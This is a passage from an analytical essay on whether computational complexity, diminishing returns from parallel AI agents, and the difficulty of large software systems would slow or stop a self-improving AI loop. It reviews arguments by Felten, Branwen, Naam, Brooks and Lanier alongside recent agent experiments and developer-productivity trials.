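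The result depends on an assumption that the chess data don't support. Felten's equation says that a designer of a given ability adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year. But the algorithms in his own example grew exponentially, so human programmers, who weren't becoming any more intelligent, were adding a roughly fixed *percentage* each year. If the designer's ability sets the percentage instead, the equation becomes

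$$\frac{1}{I}\frac{dI}{dt} = k\log I$$

and log *I* grows exponentially, which makes *I* itself grow much faster than exponentially. This version is too optimistic, because it leaves out the growing effort that chess programmers needed to keep up their pace. Still, the same relationship between intelligence and skill can produce either a crawl or an explosion, so a straight line on a graph of chess ratings can't tell us which to expect.

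Felten found it very plausible that machine design has returns like those in chess, but admitted that "we can't know for sure." He thought that plausibility was enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur, and to put the burden of proof on those who expect one.

### Branwen's replies

Branwen breaks the complexity argument into premises and thinks most of them are questionable or false. One premise is that intelligent agents need exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is very hard to solve exactly in the worst case. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. A delivery company doesn't need to close that last gap, which can take an enormous amount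 of computation.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, meaning differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Branwen notes that carefully optimised code and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. How much this helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the size, a program 100 times as fast can handle a problem ten times as large in the same time. For 3-SAT by brute force, it can handle six or seven more variables.

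Branwen's other main reply is that a small advantage can decide a contest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, had a peak rating of about 2882, and the best program in 2016 was rated 3358. With a rating 17% higher, the program should score about 94% against Carlsen in single games and win 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from Felten's straight line that exponential progress in computing achieved little.

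These arguments are strong against Branwen's main target, the claim that AI will never be much more powerful than people. They give weaker support to the idea that the loop accelerates. Faster code raises the constant *c* in the law of motion without changing β or λ, and beating every human at something doesn't make the next improvement easier to find. Branwen also argues that as improvements get harder, a capable AI would acquire more computing power, but a software intelligence explosion has to happen without additional computing power.

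The complexity objection works only if designing better AI is hard in typical cases and even for approximate solutions. Nobody has shown that it is. Parts of the job, such as laying out circuits on a chip, are hard in the worst case, but engineers do them every day by accepting good solutions instead of perfect ones. Similarly, finding the best possible settings for a neural network is intractable in general, but AI companies train networks by finding settings that work. Even if the objection fails, acceleration still requires a return to research above 1, which complexity theory can't establish.

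The theory may also be less settled than it was when Felten and Branwen wrote. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved it. OpenAI checked its proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker result than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, which had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Enter.co's *OpenAI dice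 que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three organisers have said nobody should treat their involvement as certification.

Even if the proofs are correct, constant factors, which Branwen counts in favour of powerful AI, make this theoretical breakthrough useless in practice. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, and the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

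### Solving a problem sooner and solving a harder one

Branwen also argues that AI could transform the world without being better than humans at any particular problem, because software can be copied and billions of human-level minds would be enough. Copies matter even more in the simplest loop on fixed chips, where better algorithms add to research effort only by allowing more copies to run.

Some of the extra work is duplicated, which is what λ below 1 represents. Other work has to be done in sequence, because a researcher often can't design the next experiment until the last one has finished. If a tenth of a project is sequential, even unlimited copies can make it at most ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the tools available at any time limit how much research effort a field can absorb. It treats the technology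 for dividing up work and combining the results as a separate input to progress, and gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example.

Toby Ord of Oxford University has estimated λ for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports his range as 0.5 to 0.7, so 100 agents would get a job done 10 to 25 times as fast as one. Ord notes that this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Historical estimates of the return to research already include the duplicated work of human researchers, so they need no correction if agents duplicate work to the same degree.

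A faster researcher can't necessarily solve harder problems. Suppose one attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success. A hundred independent attempts then have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, provided someone can recognise the right answer. But if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance. For that problem, a better researcher would be far more useful than more copies of the same one.

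### Naam's review of parallel agents

Naam's October 2026 review on Noah Smith's blog centres on this distinction. He concludes that running more agents helps solve many problems quickly, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very fast and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

He mainly disputes what models of the intelligence explosion assume about adding researchers. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, so researchers would have to help one another more than they get in one another's way.

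Naam compares this with progressively weaker returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling it takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2, it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1, 1,024 times as many. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, since each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount of output. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse, and that returns in experiments with up to about 100 agents fall far below what the models assume.

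If research speed depended on the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, the loop would almost certainly die out. For a company with a million of them, doubling efficiency would mean having two million, which would raise the logarithm by only 5%. Progress would then speed up only if β were below about 0.07, meaning that ideas barely became harder to find.

But Naam's evidence mostly concerns how hard a problem a group of agents can solve, while the λ in the law of motion concerns how fast research progresses. A group that finds the same improvements as a single agent, only sooner, still speeds up AI research, so the next model arrives earlier. Naam replies that the loop will probably need conceptual breakthroughs to sustain itself, and that parallel search looks much less useful for finding them. This is plausible, though he presents it as his expectation and acknowledges that he has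 less experimental data than he would like.

### Experiments with up to 100 agents

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, which appeared the month after Naam's review, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks that a program could score, such as writing faster code for AI chips, formalising a mathematical proof and finding ways to attack a web browser. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours. They compared independent agents, a single large team whose members shared a forum, and several small teams working separately, counting only the best result in each case.

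Adding more independent agents soon stopped helping much, and 50 of them got at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. A single large team's score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried this. Ten separate teams of ten did best, beating the team of 100 by 8% to 30% on those four tasks and 100 independent agents by an average of 27% across all 12.

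Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If the score of one attempt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts is expected to score about

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

Here σ is a standard deviation, not an elasticity. According to this formula, the best of 100 attempts is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a billion is about 6.4. The best result grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts, so Naam's pessimism is justified for independent copies.

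Working together can raise the mean, however. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, a single agent averaged 52.1, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten that could share its discoveries averaged 79.0. Giving a single agent 12 hours instead of six added less than a point. On the proof task, the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8, so the teams seem to have done more than reach the same answer sooner.

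Good organisation sometimes even made up for a weaker model. On the proof task, eight of these teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for five agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same total price. A table published by R&D World (2026) suggests something similar for BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Several agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.5, while a single agent running the company's more capable Mythos 5 scored 88.0.

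Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit Naam's view better. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to 10 produced most of the gain. A group of 100 agents did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when each group had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

A physics search for unusual materials showed a similar pattern. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports the best scores that groups of agents of different sizes reached, and how long they took to reach several intermediate scores.

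| Agents | Best score | Hours to reach 2 | Hours to reach 5 | Hours to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 2.8 | 5.5 | never |
| 18 | 10.56 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The largest group had nearly ten times as many agents as the smallest and reached the lowest level four times as fast. That implies a λ of about 0.6, in the middle of Ord's range. But going from 18 agents to 48 did not speed up progress at the higher levels and barely raised the final score. These are single runs, and another run with 18 agents reached only 4.39, so luck or details of the set-up may matter more than the number of agents.

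Whether a team of agents is worth its cost seems to depend on the task. In one comparison in *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team made a program 2.13 times as fast for $300, while a single agent with the same budget made it 1.65 times as fast. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference at equal cost, but its agents did short household chores in a text-based simulation. Understanding AI describes work by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Improving the efficiency of AI software fits that description well, but deciding which new idea is worth a month of experiments does not.

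Many of these experiments may also understate what later agents will do, because, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out, developers mostly used prompts to get early groups of agents to cooperate. OpenAI has since begun training some of its models alongside other agents, according to its researcher Noam Brown. However, in *s$^3$* (2026), agents trained in groups of four could combine scattered information in groups of up to twelve, but struggled in groups of sixteen.

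### OpenAI's mathematics results

The most famous use of parallel agents involved far more than 100. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's answer is that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations break down after a finite time. The run used 880,000 hours of agent time, so a single agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work.

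The proof is probably right, but its verification has been messy. TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute had not accepted it at the time of the announcement. OpenAI published a Lean version with the paper, which should have settled whether the proof was correct, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also say that the result drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the agents started closer to the answer than the announcement implied.

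It isn't clear that the number of agents mattered much. Brown has said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well as 10,000, and that he has no evidence the problem needed the larger number. OpenAI hasn't tested this because such runs are expensive. Brown gave most of the credit to the model, saying, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

OpenAI's next release supports him. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, from an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that a single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but people still need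 to check many others.

The claims of 26 October vary more in how far outsiders can check them. Besides the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around in. It published the model's output for both. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is part of another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so it is weak evidence until other experts can read it.

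Even without the doubtful cases, these results count against the complexity objection. Finding proofs is intractable in the worst case, yet a better model found many that mathematicians had failed to find, often with modest computing power. The results also suggest that Naam is right to value better minds over more minds. That is a problem for a loop in which algorithms only make the same AI cheaper to run, but less of a problem if each generation is also more capable, as in Tadepalli's model. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because an agent can work on a proof without waiting for experiments. In AI research, agents do have to wait, and Brown doubts that swarms will bring a hundredfold speed-up any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold one.

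## The difficulty of building large software systems

Once an improvement to AI is found, someone still has to build it into a working system. Programmers have struggled with large systems since at least 1968, when attendees at a NATO conference coined the term "software crisis" for projects that ran late, went over budget and produced unreliable programs. If a self-improving AI is itself a large program, its complexity might limit how fast it can improve.

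### Why large programs resist change

The parts of a program depend on one another, often in ways that nobody wrote down. Suppose an online shop stores its prices in dollars, and a programmer switches to cents to avoid rounding errors. She updates the page that displays prices but forgets the refund program, which a colleague wrote years ago. The refund program reads 2,000 cents as 2,000 dollars and pays customers 100 times too much. Each piece works by itself, and the fault appears far from the change that caused it. A program with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that could interact like this, and one with 200 parts has 19,900.

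Testing can't catch every such fault. A program with 30 on/off settings has over a billion possible combinations of them. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 12 days, and ten more settings would raise that to 35 years. Programmers therefore test a small selection, and users find some of the remaining faults.

Users also tend to discover what they want only after trying a version that does something else. By then, other parts of the program may depend on the choices that have to change.

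### Essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, gave the best-known account of why better tools don't solve these problems. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks 1986) distinguishes the essential difficulties of software from the accidental ones. The essential difficulties are deciding exactly what a program should do, designing how its parts fit together, and testing that design. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow computers and awkward programming languages.

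Brooks thought that the biggest past gains had come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing out a machine's individual instructions, had made them at least five times as productive. But the possible gain is limited by the share of effort that accidental difficulties take up. If that share is *a*, removing them completely multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). A fivefold gain means that at least 80% of the earlier work had been accidental. A further gain of tenfold would require at least 90% of the remaining work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that it was.

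He gave several reasons why the essential part is hard. Programmers merge similar pieces of code into one, so a larger program has more different parts, and its complexity grows much faster than its size. Programmers also have to deal with arbitrary rules that other people chose for their own systems, whereas a physicist can hope to find simple laws behind a complicated world. Successful programs keep changing, because users find new uses for them and they outlive the machines they first ran on. And software has no natural shape to draw, which makes it harder to think about and explain to colleagues.

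Brooks expected little help from AI. The techniques of 1986 were each specific to one problem, and he couldn't see how recognising images, for example, would make much difference to programming. His doubt was reasonable at the time, but his argument about accidental difficulties concerns tools that leave the essential work to people. If AI can also specify, design and test programs, then faster or more numerous AI workers speed up the essential work too. The limit on that speedup depends on which parts of the work AI can't do, as in the weak-link model.

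Brooks's claim was narrower than people often assume. He denied that any *single* development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, but thought that steady effort on many fronts should. He also said that software productivity would never double every two years. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved much faster than that, but this measures the efficiency of algorithms, and Brooks was writing about the productivity of programmers.

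### Adding programmers to a late project

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book about managing software projects, Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. New programmers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. A larger team also has more coordinating to do. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950.

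Suppose each programmer loses 1% of their time to talking with each colleague. Ten programmers then do as much as about nine working without interruption, 50 do as much as about 25, and 100 do as much as one. Companies avoid this by dividing the work so that most people rarely need to talk to each other, which is possible only if the software can be divided in the same way.

AI removes some of the problem, because a new AI programmer can start as a copy of one that already knows the system, and nobody has to stop work to teach it. But the copies still have to avoid undoing one another's changes, and in the experiments with parallel agents, several small teams did better than one large one. In the law of motion, the need to coordinate lowers λ. Brooks's argument was about projects that are already late, so it doesn't show that a company with years to reorganise its work would gain nothing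 from more programmers.

### Lanier on brittle software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, turned these frustrations into an objection to the intelligence explosion. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, criticised the belief that computers would become "ultra-intelligent masters of physical matter and life" by about 2020. His argument has three main premises:

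- Computers can design ever better successors only if someone first writes software far better than any that exists.
- Faster hardware has not produced much better software, and has often produced slower and more bloated programs.
- The main reason is that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", so a small error can stop a whole program.

From these he concluded that exponential progress in hardware would not be enough without further intellectual breakthroughs.

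Lanier illustrated the waste of hardware gains with a program that indexed the files on his laptop for searching. Ten years earlier, indexing had taken about an hour, but on a far faster laptop he had to leave it running overnight. He blamed this partly on algorithms whose running time grows faster than the amount of data, and partly on hard disks, whose capacity had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them. The disks are the better explanation, because standard indexing methods take only a little more than twice as long when the data double. The slower program was also indexing many more files, so some of the hardware gain had gone into doing more work.

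Lanier's account of old code is more convincing. As a program grows, more of it consists of code written for earlier purposes, and joining pieces from different contexts creates many small incompatibilities. Making code easier for future programmers to work with takes time, so each programmer in a hurry leaves the next one with a harder job. He thought this might happen even if the programmers weren't human.

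He didn't claim to know whether the difficulty was intrinsic to software or came from human error, but he suggested evolution might have the same problem. Living things and computer systems both develop in layers, and the layers that change quickly don't seem able to change very much. Germs soon become resistant to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, he doubted that a neural network running on Linux could grow with the hardware until it had a moment of insight and rewrote its own operating system.

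This example has become much less convincing. Language models are neural networks that typically run on Linux, and they have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing most of the code that some AI companies use. They improved this much without having to rewrite the operating system, which changed fairly little over the same period.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil replied to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that software development was also improving exponentially, only more slowly than hardware. He cited his own 40 years in software, writing that his teams of three or four people could by then achieve in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. He also pointed out that a $50 program could recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, though Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition had improved.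 Both relied heavily on examples they had chosen themselves, so neither showed how software as a whole had changed.

In Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006), Lanier went further and called software the only known informational structure that breaks before it bends. The open-source programmer Eric Raymond answered in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006) that genes break too, since changing a single letter of DNA in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can have drastic effects. That is a good answer to the claim that software is unique, but it doesn't make software any easier to improve. Lanier had also already suggested that nature has its own software crisis.

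### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that nobody could write software capable of starting an intelligence explosion without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They thought this understanding would come slowly because of a "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become.

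AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out the premises of Allen and Greaves's argument against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software can come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. The argument works only if all three routes take until after 2045. Allen and Greaves thought that duplicating a brain would also require understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with flight, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate how the bird flies, because one also has to know how its parts work together.

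Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen didn't appear to have read his book. His main argument was that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain itself, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes once compressed. The genome can't specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so most of the brain's structure must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

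That is a strong reply to the claim that people would have to work out every connection separately, but a weaker argument that the design is easy to find. A short program can take a very long time to discover, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one. The genome also does nothing without a cell to read it and a body in which the brain can develop and learn.

Kurzweil also gave evidence that software improves. He reported that the time needed to solve one production-planning problem fell from 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this speedup and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, for a total of about 43 million. The algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year, which is a much better answer to Lanier than an anecdote about small teams. But this is only one problem, and many families of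 algorithms have hardly improved for decades.

Lincoln Cannon (2011) gave a simpler reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He had brain scans in mind, where this is doubtful for the reason Allen and Greaves gave about the bird. But his general point was correct. AI developers built language models without a deep theory of cognition, by training networks on large amounts of text and keeping what worked. No intelligence explosion has followed so far, so Allen and Greaves could still be right that starting one requires more understanding, though their claim is much harder to believe now than it was in 2011.

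The complexity brake is a claim that β is high in fields that study complicated things, so it may apply to machine learning as well as neuroscience. If it does, researchers can estimate β for machine learning from the history of AI, without relying on a figure from neuroscience.

### Experience of commercial software

Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of AI who had worked as a software engineer, suggested in his essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that people with more experience of commercial software tended to expect a slower takeoff (the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable). If the experience causes the difference, people who have never maintained a large program may be underestimating how long improvements take.

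This pattern is good evidence only if it is real and if some lessons from building commercial software also apply to AI systems improving themselves. Both are uncertain. Few people had published views on the speed of takeoff, and those who had differed in many other ways. People drawn to abstract arguments about superintelligence may be less likely to take jobs at software companies, whatever the truth about takeoff. And people who work in human teams learn a lot about meetings, staff turnover and forgotten decisions, some of which wouldn't affect AI programmers. The pattern has probably weakened since, because many of the people who now expect fast progress build very large software systems at AI companies.

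### Loosemore and Goertzel on software complexity

Sandberg listed software complexity among the possible bottlenecks, and Loosemore and Goertzel gave two replies. First, they argued that an AI that understood its own software as well as a human does could improve it far beyond what humans had managed, because it could connect directly to programming tools, including systems that prove whether code is correct. Second, they argued that the AI could leave its software unchanged and move to hardware a thousand times as fast.

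The argument starts with a machine that is already smart enough to understand its own design and work in an AI laboratory, and sets aside the possibility that complexity would prevent people from building it. These assumptions leave out a large part of the objection. No human can read the billions of numbers in a language model and explain how it works, so an AI with human ability wouldn't automatically understand itself either. It might not need to, since it could improve the training process, which people understand fairly well. Direct access to programming tools is an advantage, and AI agents already have it.

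Faster hardware is a weaker reply. It doesn't help a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. Moving a large AI system to new chips also takes a lot of software work. And the reply replaces a software problem with a hardware one, because someone has to design and manufacture chips a thousand times as fast.

### Abilities that are learned

All these arguments predate modern language models, and most are based on the idea that intelligence is something programmers write. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in a collection of objections and replies called *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, compared minds to cities. He thought both improve best through gradual changes, because their many parts depend on one another and nobody knows enough to redesign the whole thing at once.

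Training avoids much of this difficulty. The code that defines a language model is short. In nanoGPT, a teaching program by Andrej Karpathy that can reproduce a small version of GPT-2, the model takes about 300 lines and the training procedure about 300 more. None of this code contains rules of grammar or facts about France. The model's abilities come from its parameters, which training adjusts together in small steps to improve the model's predictions. Training works without anyone having mapped how the parameters interact.

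Learned systems also tolerate imprecision better than ordinary programs do. Developers routinely round a model's parameters to a quarter of their original precision to save memory, and the model usually loses little of its ability. Deleting three-quarters of the digits from an ordinary program would stop it from running. Lanier's description of software as brittle therefore fits the code around a language model but not the model itself.

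Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the handheld computer company Palm, recognized that intelligence would have to be learned and thought this would slow self-improvement. The same collection quotes him arguing that intelligence "isn't a matter of writing software", because machines will need training in each field, which takes time and deliberate attention. The collection's reply is that many copies could gain experience at once and share what they learned. Training has replaced much of the difficulty of programming with a need for data and computing power, so objections about those inputs matter more now than when Lanier wrote.

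### The software around the model

A machine-learning system can be large even if its core is short. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google published *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. "Technical debt" is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. They argued that the learning code was a tiny fraction of a real machine-learning system, and that most of the rest collected data, checked it, managed computers and delivered results. A mature system could be 95% "glue code", written only to connect one package to another.

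Sculley and colleagues also found that machine-learning systems have a kind of dependence that ordinary programs don't, which they summed up as "changing anything changes everything". Changing one source of data may change how much weight a model trained on it gives to every other source. Programmers can look up which functions call which, but there is no such record for data, so one team can easily break another team's model without knowing that the other team was using its output.

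Some of this is now out of date. Many systems then relied on large numbers of input signals that engineers chose by hand, and a language model that reads raw text needs fewer of them. But the need to collect and filter data, train on many machines, and serve the finished model to users has grown.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest model on up to about 16,000 chips. The chips had to work in step, so a fault in one could halt them all. Over 54 days, unexpected failures interrupted the training 419 times, or about once every three hours. Known or suspected hardware faults caused more than three-quarters of these interruptions. Software restarted the training from saved copies, and staff had to step in only a few times, so the system still spent over 90% of its time on useful training.

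The failures would matter more in a larger run. With ten times as many chips, each as reliable as before, an interruption would come about every 19 minutes. If each one stopped training for ten minutes, the company would lose over half its training time, compared with about 5% at Meta's scale. Larger training runs therefore need better ways to recover from failures. A software intelligence explosion wouldn't face this problem, since it would happen without adding chips.

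Faults in software can be harder to trace than broken chips. In April 2025, OpenAI staff described how engineers training GPT-4.5 traced several seemingly unrelated problems to a single rare bug in how PyTorch, a standard programming library, added up numbers. The staff also estimated that five to ten people could now train a model like GPT-4 from scratch, although GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in doing something for the first time. A self-improvement loop would face that difficulty repeatedly because it has to keep building new models.

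Serving models to users is also difficult. In September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which explained why Claude had been giving some users worse answers. One bug sent under 1% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another appeared when engineers removed a workaround that they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. Anthropic's own tests had missed problems that users noticed. The symptoms also varied across the three kinds of chip that ran Claude, and the company took weeks to untangle them.

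These are the problems that Brooks and Lanier described, and they occurred at companies with some of the best programmers in the world. The problems delayed work and annoyed customers, but the companies fixed them and later released better models.

### How complexity changes the return to research

Complexity can make the loop fizzle only if it becomes more of a burden as AI improves.

*The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, an online discussion from 2011, concerns an MIT study that modelled a technology as a set of components and mapped the connections between them. The study found that more complex technologies improved more slowly.

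A toy model shows why this could happen. Suppose engineers try random redesigns of a part, and each doubling of the part's efficiency halves the chance that a new design beats the old one. Each doubling then takes twice as much work as the last, so β is 1 and, with no duplicated work, *r* is also 1. Now suppose two parts depend on each other so closely that both redesigns must succeed at once. The chance then falls to a quarter with each doubling, so β is 2 and *r* is 0.5. If *d* parts must change together, *r* is 1/*d*, and a closed loop slows down for any *d* above 1.

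Engineers don't choose designs at random, and they try to keep *d* low. One participant in the discussion asked how much modular design, in which each part hides its inner workings from the others, could reduce the problem. Most estimates of *r* for AI software are at or above 1, which suggests either that modular design has helped a good deal or that the parts were never so closely tied.

Those estimates already include how much complexity has slowed human researchers, so the objection has to be that this burden will grow faster than it has in the past, perhaps because AI systems add code more quickly than anyone can keep it in order. The table shows how high the historical *r* would have to be for the loop to accelerate if each doubling of efficiency also used up an extra share of the effort available for new improvements.

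| Extra loss of useful effort with each doubling | *r* must exceed |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 5% | 1.08 |
| 10% | 1.18 |
| 20% | 1.47 |
| 50% | no value is enough |

With a loss of 10% per doubling, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 would still be just above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Nobody has measured this loss for AI development, and it could be negative if AI systems are good at tidying up old code.

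### Errors that slow the loop and errors that stop it

Most errors only cause delays. If a new version of a program fails, programmers can go back to the last one that worked. Lanier joked that a Windows crash would save humanity from superintelligent robots, which would be left begging people to reboot them. That seems unlikely, since Meta's training system restarted itself hundreds of times in under two months.

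Repairs can also cause new faults. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks put the chance of this at 20–50% for each repair. If a repair causes *b* new faults on average, getting rid of one fault and its consequences takes

$$1+b+b^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-b}$$

repairs. At Brooks's figures, that is between 1.25 and 2, which is a tolerable cost. At *b* = 0.9 it is 10. Once *b* reaches 1, the repairs never end, and the program gets no better however many programmers work on it. More programmers, or faster ones, would just produce new faults more quickly. Complexity can therefore look like a modest cost for years and then bring progress to a halt, if *b* rises as the system grows. The remedy is to rewrite the program or divide it up before that happens, which people have done many times with old software.

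Undetected errors are more dangerous in a self-improvement loop than in ordinary software. Suppose an AI company chooses between training methods using a faulty test that favours worse ones. The company would build its next model with a worse method, and that model might help write the next test. Restoring an earlier version is easy, but someone has to notice that it was better. Anthropic learned of its bugs partly because customers complained. A company that used its newest models only for its own research would have fewer outsiders to tell it that something was wrong.

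## How AI agents perform on large codebases

AI agents now work on programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, so researchers can measure how much the difficulty of large systems limits the agents.

The results of studies on AI agents depend on what the studies count. An agent may write code that no reviewer accepts. A company can accept the code but never release the product, and a released product can get harder to change every year. If complexity is as serious an obstacle as Lanier thought, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the number of working products.

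### Trials with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early measurement, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

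This setting favours the complexity objection. A developer who has worked on a program for five years knows many undocumented dependencies that an AI tool has to work out from the code. But the trial is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models of 2026.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI. The new developers' tasks took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

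METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine others that take five hours either way. AI saves her 28% of her time, but if she leaves out the 20-hour task, the measured saving is zero.

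METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

The trial is therefore poor evidence of how large the gain is. It's better evidence that the slowdown of early 2025 didn't last, since most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it was. These problems will also get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

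### What developers report

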